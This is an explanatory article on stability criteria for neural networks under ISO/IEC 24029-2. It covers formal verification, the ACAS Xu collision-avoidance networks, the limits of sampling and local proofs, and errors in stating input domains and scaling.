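# Stability criteria for neural networks: checking behaviour over a whole domain, beyond training and validation samples

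## What a stability criterion is

A stability criterion for a neural network is a rule for deciding whether the network's output stays the same, or nearly the same, for every input in a stated domain. The term comes from ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in August 2023. An accuracy test counts the network's right answers on a list of examples, whereas a stability criterion covers every input in the domain, including inputs that nobody has collected. Deciding whether a network meets the criterion therefore usually takes a mathematical argument about the network itself.

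### A trained network as a fixed function

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A layer of these units therefore computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. The whole network is the composition of its layers (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the label is usually the class with the highest score, though a few classifiers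 use the lowest.

Training searches for good weights. Once it ends, the weights stop changing and the network is a fixed function f, which anyone with the weights can write down. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a small network as a running example, with one input, two ReLU units and one output that always equals the input. The network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which gives 3 − 0 = 3 for x = 3 and 0 − 3 = −3 for x = −3.

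Developers usually divide their data into a training set, which they use to fit the weights, a validation set, which they use to compare versions and choose settings, and a test set, which they hold back for a final estimate of performance. All three sets are finite, but the function f has a value at every point of its input space. Between any two inputs in these sets there are usually others on which nobody has run the network. Developers expect the network to generalise, that is, to behave correctly on those inputs too.

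### The definitions in ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving facts about it. The joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, prepared it with a European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. It is for AI developers who use neural networks and have to assess their robustness, which is roughly the ability to maintain a level of performance when conditions vary.

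It defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, described by attributes of the environment, such as the distance to another aircraft or the smallest face that a camera system has to recognise. It defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, and a criterion as a rule that can serve as the basis of a judgement or decision.

"Extent" makes stability a matter of degree, while a decision needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to fix how much change is acceptable. (ISO/IEC's draft of a further part of the series, on statistical methods, has a definition without degrees: the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations.)

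Under clause 5.3.2, a stability criterion must determine whether the property holds throughout a given domain, not just on a list of examples or on part of the domain, such as the training or validation data. Let D be the domain, S a finite list of examples from it, and P(x) the statement that the network behaves as required at x. Checking the examples establishes P(x) only for every x in S. The criterion is met only if P(x) is true for every x in D, so a single failure anywhere in D means it is not met.

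Whoever states a criterion must define at least:

- the domain value space, which fixes the inputs that the claim covers;
- the output value space, which is the quantity under judgement, for instance the scores, the label or a physical value;
- the stability property expected, which fixes what has to stay the same and how closely.

Without all of these, the claim is not definitely true or false. For example, "this network is stable for distances above 50,000 feet" can be true of the label but false of the scores, because the scores can change a lot while the same class still scores highest. The clause also sets conditions for using a criterion to compare models.

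A stability criterion also depends on knowledge from outside the network. ISO/IEC describe it as well suited to domains where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout, and the developer has to know that from another source. Stability does not guarantee a correct answer. A network that outputs the same label for every input passes any test of label stability, even if the label is wrong. *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, from MathWorks, the company behind the MATLAB software, calls a network stable if small input changes cause no drastic output changes, and robust if it is both stable and correct. ISO/IEC use the terms more loosely, treating stability as one of several robustness properties.

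Properties also differ in how much of the input space they cover. A local property concerns the neighbourhood of one given input x₀. In the notation that MathWorks uses, with ε for the largest input change considered and δ for the largest output change allowed, local stability at x₀ means:

if |x − x₀| ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ.

A global property covers the whole domain D. It requires that any two inputs in D within ε of each other have outputs within δ of each other. ISO/IEC note that people verify local properties more often because they are easier to specify, but that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset. Proving a local property around each of a thousand test images leaves the inputs between those neighbourhoods unchecked.

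### Neighbouring properties and other meanings of the word

The standard contains three related properties. Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change, and a sensitivity criterion is usually a threshold on that variation. Relevance concerns which inputs matter most to an output, and a relevance property compares the ranking of inputs with the one the developer expects. Reachability concerns how the network and its environment behave over many steps, such as whether an aircraft using a collision-avoidance network can ever end up in a collision.

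Outside the standard, "stability" has two older technical meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. One comes from learning theory, where a learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example changes the resulting model's errors only slightly. That definition compares models trained on slightly different data, whereas a stability criterion varies the input to a single trained network.

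In control engineering, "stability" usually has the sense that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave it in the 1890s. An equilibrium of a physical system is stable if the system stays close to it for all later time whenever it starts close enough. This closed-loop stability is a property of the controlled system, and a network whose output varies little with its input does not guarantee it. For example, a controller that outputs zero for every input is as stable as a function can be, but it will let a pole balanced on a cart fall over. Liu and colleagues exclude closed-loop stability from their survey of verification methods.

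### How a formal check works

ISO/IEC describe a classical formal check in three steps. The analyst builds a model that captures all possible behaviours of the system, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and applies a formal method to decide whether the model meets the requirement. Building the model is hard for many kinds of software, but it is mostly done already for a trained network, because the weights and the layer formula define f completely.

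The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A counterexample is a concrete input in the domain (or a pair of inputs, if the property compares two) that breaks the property. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example with f(x) = x, the function that the two-unit network above computes. The property requires an output of at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 is in the domain and gives 0.99, so the property is false. If the property required an output of at least 0.9 instead, it could be proved in one line. An inconclusive result leaves open whether the property is true, because the method ran out of time or its reasoning was too coarse.

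Two features of a method determine how far to trust its verdict. A method is sound if it never reports a proof when the property is false. In the example just given, a tool would be unsound if it tried 1, 1.05 and 1.1, found no violation and reported a proof, because 0.99 breaks the property.

A method is complete if, given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample. A method that bounds each unit separately is incomplete. For example, changing one sign in the two-unit network makes it compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. For inputs from −1 to 1, the output never exceeds 1. But each unit can reach 1 on its own, so the method can only bound the sum by 2. It therefore cannot confirm that the output stays below 1.5, even though this is true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network outputs, describes the same situation as a "don't know" state that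 arises from loose bounds. Such a method is still sound, meaning that any proof it reports is valid.

Authors differ on how to classify a false alarm, which is a reported violation that isn't real. Liu and colleagues treat it as a failure of completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats it as a failure of soundness, because its definition of soundness requires genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs. The difference matters little if the tool has to provide the input that supposedly causes the violation, because anyone can then run the network on that input and check.

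Proofs are harder to check from outside. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that a method can be sound in theory and still report a false proof because of a programming error. If no other tool can find a counterexample, the error stays hidden. For the field's annual competition, the team behind one leading verifier therefore proposed a set of problems in which every property is false and some of the counterexamples are deliberately hard to find, as described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Any proof reported on that set probably points to a bug.

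The scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reflects the same priorities. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct results earn. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must provide a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it in a fixed reference environment. Since 2026, the counterexample must lie inside the stated domain, with no tolerance at the edges.

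### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the evidence on domain-wide checking comes from the ACAS Xu networks, a family of small networks. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. When another aircraft (the intruder) is near, it gives its own aircraft (the ownship) one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

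The original system looks its advisories up in a table of scores. Even after its makers had thinned the table by a factor of 180 it took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, where something under 120 megabytes would do. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to approximate the table instead. One large network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They then divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five previous advisories. That leaves five inputs for each network, whose units and ranges MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists:

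| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) |
| Angle to intruder, relative to ownship heading | −π to π radians |
| Heading of intruder, relative to ownship heading | −π to π radians |
| Speed of ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Together, these five ranges form a five-dimensional box, which is the natural domain for a criterion that covers a whole network.

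The networks that Katz and colleagues checked, and that most later work uses, have six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in all. Each network outputs five scores, one per advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. Two versions are in use, and a value of ε can be interpreted only if one knows which version it refers to. One version takes inputs in the units given in the table. The other, from the competition's repository, takes rescaled inputs. MathWorks gives the rescaled distance range as −0.3284 to 0.6799, and a change of 0.01 on that scale is about 600 feet.

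Stability is separate from how accurately the networks reproduce the table, and their accuracy is mixed. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with lookup tables point by point. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the states where the correct advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of the states that call for a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from the tables. Those used in the comparison hold nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, or some 450 million in all, while the table that Julian and colleagues describe holds 120 million, so the networks were probably trained on a different edition.

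Katz and colleagues got all three verdicts on these networks. One property requires the score for clear of conflict to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. They proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Another property concerns a single network, used when the previous advisory was weak left. If the vertical separation is large, that network should output either clear of conflict or weak left again. The search found an input for which it output neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already hinted at this discrepancy.

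## What a check on examples can and cannot establish

A domain described by ranges of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs, but a test checks only finitely many of them. How well the test results support a claim about the whole domain depends on how the tester chose the examples and what else the tester knows about the network.

### A failure between the grid points

The gap shows up even in a network with one input x between 0 and 1, four ReLU units and one output:

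f(x) = 0.2·ReLU(x) + 100·[ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.510)]

The output of this example network is 0.2x except for a spike between x = 0.500 and x = 0.510, which is one hundredth of the domain. Only the first unit is active up to 0.500. The second unit then becomes active, and the output climbs from 0.1 to 0.601 at x = 0.505. There the third unit reverses the slope, and the output falls to 0.102 at x = 0.510. From that point on, the three terms in the bracket cancel out.

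| x | f(x) | Multiple of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.490 | 0.098 | yes |
| 0.495 | 0.099 | no |
| 0.500 | 0.100 | yes |
| 0.505 | 0.601 | no |
| 0.510 | 0.102 | yes |
| 0.520 | 0.104 | yes |

Suppose the stability property requires any two inputs at most ε = 0.01 apart to have outputs at most δ = 0.05 apart. A tester runs the network at all 101 multiples of 0.01 in the domain and compares neighbours. The outputs of each neighbouring pair differ by 0.002, which is within the limit. But the inputs 0.495 and 0.505 are also 0.01 apart, and their outputs differ by 0.502, about ten times the limit, so the network violates the property even though every pair the tester compared satisfied it.

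A grid with a step of 0.001 would expose this spike, but a narrower spike would slip through that grid too. In fact the same construction works against any finite list. Take a network g that passes on the list, and two neighbouring inputs a and b on it, with midpoint m and distance w = b − a. Adding the term

(2h/w)·[ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − b)]

changes nothing at any listed input but raises the output by h at m. With w = 0.01 and h = 0.5, this is the spike in the example network. For a network with d inputs, a similar term is ReLU(h − K·(|x₁ − c₁| + … + |x_d − c_d|)), where c is any point that is not on the list. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, and a large enough K makes the whole term zero at every listed input. So for every finite list of examples there is some network that passes on the list and fails elsewhere.

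It may be true that nobody would train such a network by accident, but the passed examples are not evidence for this, because the network with the spike passes them too. The evidence has to come from the weights or from knowledge of how training works. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) lists one such source, an analysis of the network's gradients, or slopes, that puts an upper bound on the outputs between training points. In the example network the slope reaches 100.2, which is itself a warning.

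A check on examples can also be a proof, if the examples include every possible input. If x comes from a sensor that can only report multiples of 0.01, the domain has 101 inputs, the spike is unreachable, and the tester's grid check covers the whole domain. Cofer mentions a related technique for some simple systems, rounding every input to a point in the training data before it reaches the network.

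Ordinary software testing uses structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised, as a safeguard. Cofer argues that it does not work for neural networks because full coverage is too easy to reach and does not reveal unintended behaviour. In the example network, all four units output zero at x = 0 and all four are active at x = 1, so two tests exercise every unit in both states without coming near the spike.

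### What random samples establish

A random sample instead supports a conclusion about how often the network fails. Let p be the probability that an input drawn at random breaks the requirement. The chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 per cent when p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n draws without a failure, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n, meaning that the procedure produces a false bound at most one time in twenty.

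Suppose a tester knows that the example network should output 0.2x, counts any other output as a failure and draws inputs uniformly at random from 0 to 1. Each draw has a 1 per cent chance of landing in the spike. The probability that every draw misses it is 37 per cent for 100 draws and 5 per cent for 300. The bound for 300 draws without a failure is 3/300, or 1 per cent, which equals the true failure rate.

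Detecting rare failures takes far more draws. The last column of the following table is for a failure region that a single draw has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting.

| Draws without a failure | Upper bound on failure probability | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million region |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99.97% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5% |

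With 10,000 draws, a tester will almost certainly miss such a region. Whether that matters depends on how often the system runs and how serious a failure would be. A network that runs once a second processes a million inputs in under twelve days. The bound never reaches zero, so no number of draws without a failure shows that the criterion is met.

The bound also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. If the input in operation stays between 0.500 and 0.510 half the time, perhaps because a machine normally runs at that setting, the example network fails on half of its inputs. The 300 clean draws were evenly spread, so their 1 per cent bound does not apply to that machine. The draws must also be independent, which successive readings from one flight are not.

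A third condition concerns the network. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, study "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds, which limit a model's true error rate on the basis of a sample. If developers use the same sample to choose among M possible settings of the weights, the bound has to allow for all M of them. For a neural network M is so large that the bound becomes useless. Walker and Lomuscio therefore assume that the weights were fixed independently of the sample. For a classifier tested on n examples, the true error rate is then, with 95 per cent confidence, at most the measured rate plus

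√(ln 20 / 2n).

Unlike 3/n, this margin applies even if some examples fail. It is 12.2 percentage points for 100 examples and 1.2 points for 10,000. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it by 10 per cent takes 23 per cent more examples, and cutting it by 30 per cent takes about twice the original number.

### Searching for a counterexample

A tester can search for bad inputs instead of drawing inputs at random. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make the network go wrong. A common way to find one is projected gradient descent. It starts from some input, computes the direction in which the output changes fastest, takes a small step that way, moves the input back into the permitted region if the step has left it, and repeats.

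A violation found by the search proves that the property is false, but the property may still be false if the search finds none. Suppose the example network must never output more than 0.3, and the search moves uphill in steps of 0.02. Starting from x = 0.305, it reaches 0.505 after ten steps, where the output is 0.601. Starting from 0.295, it steps from 0.495 to 0.515, passing over the spike without detecting it, and ends at x = 1 with an output of 0.2.

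More starting points and smaller steps make a search more likely to find a counterexample, but it still tests only individual inputs. The verification competition includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, projected gradient descent has difficulty finding these even in small networks built from standard layers. To rule out a counterexample, a method has to account for all the inputs in a region at once.

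### The draft standard on statistical methods

ISO/IEC 24029-3, the planned companion to the standard that contains the stability criterion, covers statistical methods. The draft is dated 8 December 2025. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it as under development in June 2026.

The draft offers sampling as a complement to formal methods because the input space can be very large. Camera images, speech and data from sensor networks have so many dimensions that an exhaustive check is hard. ISO/IEC present formal methods as a way to demonstrate robustness under "locally varying conditions", whereas sampling can cover a wider range of inputs. Sampling can also test changes that are hard to define as a mathematical region. For example, a tester can swap neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address at the end, and count how often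 the output changes.

According to the draft, statistical approaches that estimate the probability of a violation are "not sound", but they can explore the entire input space and provide counterexamples. "Explore" has to mean that a sample can be drawn from anywhere in the space, since a finite number of samples cannot reach every point of a continuous space.

The assessor first sets a critical probability, taking account of the task and the domain, and then estimates how likely the network is to violate the property. If the estimate is below the critical probability, the network counts as robust for that property, even if there is a known counterexample. The example network would pass with a critical probability of 2 per cent and evenly spread inputs, because only 1 per cent of its inputs fall in the spike. It would still fail the stability criterion in ISO/IEC 24029-2.

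For rare failures, the draft points to methods that need fewer draws than plain sampling. One is multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The program draws inputs, keeps those whose outputs come closest to a violation, draws new inputs near them, and repeats. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the inputs, the final set represents a probability of one in a million, and the program needs only a few thousand draws to reach it instead of millions.

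This works well if outputs get gradually worse on the way to a failure, but in the example network they do not. Outside the spike, the highest outputs are near x = 1, so unless an early draw lands in the spike, keeping the samples with the highest outputs moves the search away from it. The estimate would then be close to zero, although the true probability is 1 per cent.

The draft gives more cautious advice on reachability, where the network controls something over many steps. Sampled sequences of actions can miss one that leads to a dangerous state, and the draft notes that the probability of the missed sequences is difficult to assess. It recommends statistical methods for reachability only if the output space has few enough dimensions and the sample of sequences is large enough.

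### Proofs around test points

One can also prove a local property in a small box around each test point, which establishes more than testing the points alone but less than a proof for the whole domain. For example, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the tool Marabou to verify the local robustness of networks that detect faults in satellite components.

Each such proof covers infinitely many inputs, so it can reveal failures that the test point does not. The example network outputs an unremarkable 0.1 at x = 0.500, but a check of the box from 0.499 to 0.501 would show that the output reaches 0.2002 at the right-hand edge, a rise that exceeds the tolerance of 0.05.

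However, the proofs apply only inside the boxes. If we draw a box of half-width 0.004 around each of the 50 test points 0.015, 0.035, 0.055, ..., 0.995, the output varies by only 0.0016 in every box, so all 50 local proofs succeed. The boxes cover 40 per cent of the domain, and the spike lies between the one that ends at 0.499 and the one that starts at 0.511.

A larger application comes from aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace ran a joint project on formal methods for machine learning. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the project, which reported in April 2023. The project's test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews on the ground would use the estimate to decide when to service or replace a part. The network takes in a window of successive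 sensor readings and is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small set of weights along its whole input.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe how they verified such an estimator. They wrote requirements such as stability and monotonicity as mathematical properties. Monotonicity means, roughly, that the estimate should move in the expected direction as signs of wear accumulate. The properties were meant to be global, but to make them manageable for existing tools, they replaced each one with a set of local properties at the points of the test dataset. They then encoded the local properties as linear constraints for a verification tool.

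Each local property was checked in two steps. First, abstract interpretation computed bounds on the output that hold for every input in a region, which can prove the property. Then simulation ran the network on concrete inputs from the region to look for a violation, which would refute the property. The property stays undecided if the bounds are too loose and the simulation finds no violation.

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, also released the estimator as a test problem for other verification tools, and the annual competition uses it. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the set contains three networks of different sizes, all trained on the same data about component wear during flight. It has three types of property:

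- Robustness properties change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5 to 40 per cent around a randomly chosen test point.
- Monotonicity properties shift the inputs by 5 to 20 per cent in one direction from such a point.
- "If-then" properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs are within given ranges.

The if-then properties are closest in form to a stability criterion because only they start from a region specified without reference to a test point.

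Kirov and colleagues report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. EASA concludes that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives, but that the tools have to scale better. These findings support the claim that engineers can carry out local proofs on an industrial network, but they do not establish the original global properties, because replacing a global property with local ones is an approximation. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge this in a note and leave empirical evidence for the approximation and an analytical bound on its error to future work.

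Part of the disagreement is about terms. Cofer, who worked on the same verification, presents an outline of a planned aviation standard that separates three requirements. Stability concerns small disturbances around the training points, generalisation concerns inputs between those points, and robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the operating domain. Under these definitions, proofs around data points are the right evidence for stability, and the gaps between the boxes come under generalisation. Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, the gaps count against the stability criterion itself, so "verified stable" can mean different things in the two settings.

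### How much of the domain the boxes cover

With one input, covering the gaps is easy, because 50 boxes of half-width 0.01 placed side by side fill the interval from 0 to 1. The number of boxes needed rises steeply with more inputs. In five dimensions, each box has sides of 0.02 and a volume of 0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032. Ten thousand of them fill at most 0.0032 per cent of the unit cube, and less if they overlap or extend outside it.

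| Number of inputs | Largest share of the unit cube that 10,000 boxes can fill | Boxes needed to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of it | 50 |
| 2 | all of it | 2,500 |
| 3 | 8% | 125,000 |
| 5 | 0.0032% | 312,500,000 |
| 10 | 0.00000000001% | about 98 quadrillion |

The five-input row is relevant to the ACAS Xu networks, whose rescaled distance range is about 1 wide. For 10,000 boxes to fill a five-dimensional unit cube, each would need a half-width of about 0.08, eight times as large. On the rescaled distance axis that is nearly 5,000 feet either way, and the correct output may well change over such a distance. Some local checks vary only two inputs and keep the others fixed, as in the smallest of the bearing-life robustness properties, so their boxes have zero volume in the full input space.

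Volume may be the wrong measure, because most of the cube may consist of combinations that never occur, such as a bearing that vibrates violently while every other reading is normal. Real inputs cluster, often near a curve or surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. Cofer lists a testing method that first computes this lower-dimensional surface and then tests there. Going by the table, if the inputs to a five-input network all lay close to a flat two-dimensional surface, a few thousand boxes might be enough to cover them.

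A tester can measure whether inputs cluster tightly enough by estimating the probability mass of the verified region, which is the probability that a new input from operation falls inside one of the boxes. In the method Walker and Lomuscio describe, the tester draws a separate sample, counts the inputs that land in the region, and computes a confidence interval for the proportion. The sample must be separate because each point at the centre of a box lies in the verified region, so reusing those points would give an estimate of 100 per cent.

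Walker and Lomuscio then use the mass to tighten the statistical bound on the network's error. They assume that the network makes no errors in the verified region, so any errors must lie outside it. This assumption requires a stability proof, a correct label at the centre of the box, and the same correct answer throughout the box. They calculate the effect for 100 test examples and a measured error rate of 5 per cent. A verified region with a mass of 4.5 per cent lowers the chance that the bound is wrong from 5 to 4.5 per cent. Halving that chance from 5 per cent requires a mass of 21 per cent. They conclude that the region needs a mass of around 10 per cent for a significant improvement.

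The effect on the margin is smaller. Walker and Lomuscio's formula for 100 examples gives a margin of 12.2 percentage points with no verified region, 11.7 points if the region has a mass of 10 per cent, and 10.0 points if it has a mass of 50 per cent. These results are theoretical, and they leave practical application to later work. They show how much clustering would help, but do not measure how much probability the boxes around real test points contain.

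Verified regions also reduce the number of inputs a tester has to check. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 random inputs land in regions where a proof already guarantees the right answer. The tester then has to check only the other 1,000. If none of those fails, the bound on the failure probability is 3 in 10,000, the same as if the tester had checked all 10,000. Having fewer inputs to check can matter a great deal if an expert has to supply each correct answer.

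Even a verified region that covers a large probability mass supports only a statement about typical inputs. Aircraft seldom come close to one another, so the encounters in which an ACAS Xu network has to order a turn would make up a small share of any sample from ordinary flight. A verified region could contain 99 per cent of that sample and still leave out most of those encounters.

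## Stating the domain

A stability criterion covers every input in its domain, so somebody has to state exactly what the domain includes. If the statement is wrong, a valid proof can miss inputs that the network actually receives and cover some that never occur.

### The parts of a domain statement

ISO/IEC require a domain to have clearly defined attributes, and recommend that a robustness specification set bounds on them. For a face detection system, the attributes could include the size of the face in pixels, the share of the face that is visible (typically more than 70 per cent) and the camera angle.

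For a network with numerical inputs, a complete statement specifies:

- the attributes, meaning the quantities that the inputs represent;
- their units and reference points, such as the direction from which an angle is counted;
- the lowest and highest value of each attribute;
- the combinations of values that can occur together;
- the scaling that turns physical quantities into the numbers the network receives.

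Engineers in aviation and the car industry call the conditions under which a system should function safely its operational design domain (ODD). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an ODD's parameters and their ranges from the relations between the parameters. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. The ranges alone define a box of parameter values, and each relation excludes some of the combinations inside it.

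For the ACAS Xu networks, MathWorks use the ranges alone. With the inputs in the order distance, angle to intruder, heading of intruder, speed of ownship and speed of intruder, the domain is the box

D = [0, 60,760] × [−π, π] × [−π, π] × [100, 1,200] × [0, 1,200].

The units are feet, radians and feet per second. The multiplication signs mean that any value from one range can occur with any values from the others.

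Even this simple statement is incomplete. The angles −π and π are the same direction, so headings of π − 0.005 and −π + 0.005 are only 0.01 radians apart, but their numerical values differ by about 6.27. A criterion that compares inputs within ε = 0.01 of each other will never compare these two unless the statement specifies that the range wraps round. The box also contains a separate input for every angle to the intruder at a distance of zero, where that angle has no meaning.

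### Scaling errors

Developers usually rescale the inputs before training. MathWorks give the scaling for the competition's version of the ACAS Xu networks as

scaled value = (physical value − μ) / σ,

with a different offset μ and divisor σ for each input. The table applies it to the property that Katz and colleagues stated for a distant, slow intruder, often called property 1.

| Input | μ | σ | Property 1, physical units | Property 1, scaled |
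|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | at least 55,947.691 | at least 0.60 |
| Speed of ownship | 650 | 1,100 | at least 1,145 | at least 0.45 |
| Speed of intruder | 600 | 1,200 | at most 60 | at most −0.45 |

An aviation expert can judge the physical values, but a verification tool for these networks works with their scaled versions. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch the "embedding gap".

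The tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications, shows how a scaling error could occur. It uses the ACAS Xu networks as its example and divides each input by the difference between its maximum and minimum. It sets the ownship's minimum speed to 0 instead of 100, so it divides that input by 1,200, whereas MathWorks divides by 1,100. This may be harmless if the tutorial's network file has its own scaling, but if the file is the standard rescaled version, the tool verifies the network over the wrong set of inputs.

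In property 1, which the tutorial sets as an exercise, the ownship's intended speeds run from 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second. Scaling them with a divisor of 1,200 gives values from 0.4125 to 0.4583, which correspond to 1,104 to 1,154 feet per second for a network trained with the divisor 1,100. A sound tool could then report a valid proof for those speeds while five sixths of the intended range, from 1,154 to 1,200, remained unchecked. Converting the edges of the verified box back to physical units with the scaling from training would expose the mistake.

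The tutorial's comments also give the distance in metres, whereas MathWorks uses feet. The label does not affect the calculation, but it could mislead whoever connects the sensor. If an intruder were 1,650 metres (about 5,400 feet) away and the network received the number 1,650, it would respond as if the aircraft were 1,650 feet away, less than a third of the actual distance.

One remedy is to write the specification in physical units and attach the scaling to the front of the network, so that the tool analyses both together. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) did this in *The CAISAR Platform* for ten ACAS Xu properties and compared several verification tools. The extra operations slowed some of the tools down. PyRAT proved six properties with scaled inputs but only two in physical units, and ran out of time on the rest. The Python version of Marabou did worse, reporting counterexamples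 to properties 4, 5 and 9 in physical units when none of them should have any. Specifications in physical units are easier to review, but the translation adds a step that can fail, and in this case comparing the tools revealed the failure.

### Continuous and finite domains

ISO/IEC define a "bounded domain" as a set containing a finite number of objects. Their example is the set of 8-bit colour images with n pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are at most 256³ⁿ such images. The set of all valid English sentences is infinite and therefore unbounded. In mathematics, by contrast, a set of numbers is bounded if it lies between two limits, so the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded even though it contains infinitely many numbers.

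By this definition, the ACAS Xu box is bounded if its inputs are numbers that a computer can store, but unbounded if they are real numbers, even though every attribute has a highest and a lowest value. The standard 32-bit format has just over a billion numbers from 0 to 1, so a tester could, given enough time, run the example network on every one of them. Five inputs of this kind have more than 10⁴⁵ combinations, which is too many to test.

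Most verification tools treat the domain as continuous. This includes every number a computer could store within the bounds, but does not account for rounding during the calculation.

A developer can also make the domain finite by design. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round every input to the nearest point of the lookup table before it reaches a collision-avoidance network. The table has 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, so the network can receive only 860,672 different inputs. Running their larger network on all of them took 0.9 seconds. The result also holds for continuous sensor readings, as long as the deployed system keeps the rounding step. Without that step, it would hold only at the table's points.

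Jia and Rinard had to train their own networks because the training data for the originals are not public. Their grid also covers a smaller domain. Its highest speed is 200, and property 1 concerns speeds of at least 1,145, so the grid contains no inputs to which the property applies.

Rounding also creates jumps in the output. Two readings on either side of a rounding boundary can be arbitrarily close and still reach the network as different grid points. If the example network rounds its input to multiples of 0.01, each jump is 0.002, which is within the tolerance of δ = 0.05. A network whose output differs more between neighbouring grid points could fail the criterion because of the rounding.

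Some attributes are inherently discrete. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that means "yes" at 0 and "no" at 1. A specification can allow only these two values, but each such restriction greatly increases the computation needed for verification. Specifications therefore usually allow every value from 0 to 1, including meaningless ones such as 0.97.

### Domains that are too wide or too narrow

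If the domain includes impossible inputs, the tool may return one of them as a counterexample, such as a value of 0.97 for a yes-or-no input. This disproves the property for the stated domain but gives no information about the system in use. The developer then has to judge whether the counterexample could occur and, if not, narrow the domain and rerun the check. The reason for narrowing has to come from outside the network, for example from physics. A developer who removes every counterexample without such a reason will eventually get a proof, but only for the inputs that remain.

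A proof over a domain that is too wide still covers the intended inputs, because a statement that is true of every input in a set is also true of every input in its subsets. The extra width only makes the proof harder to obtain.

If the stated domain is too narrow, a network can receive inputs outside it without any warning. In one of the test encounters that MathWorks supplies for the ACAS Xu networks, the aircraft start 87,472 feet apart, well beyond the box's limit of 60,760 feet. They would collide after 100 seconds on their present courses, so the distance shrinks by about 875 feet per second. For the first 30 seconds, the network receives inputs that no proof over the box covers.

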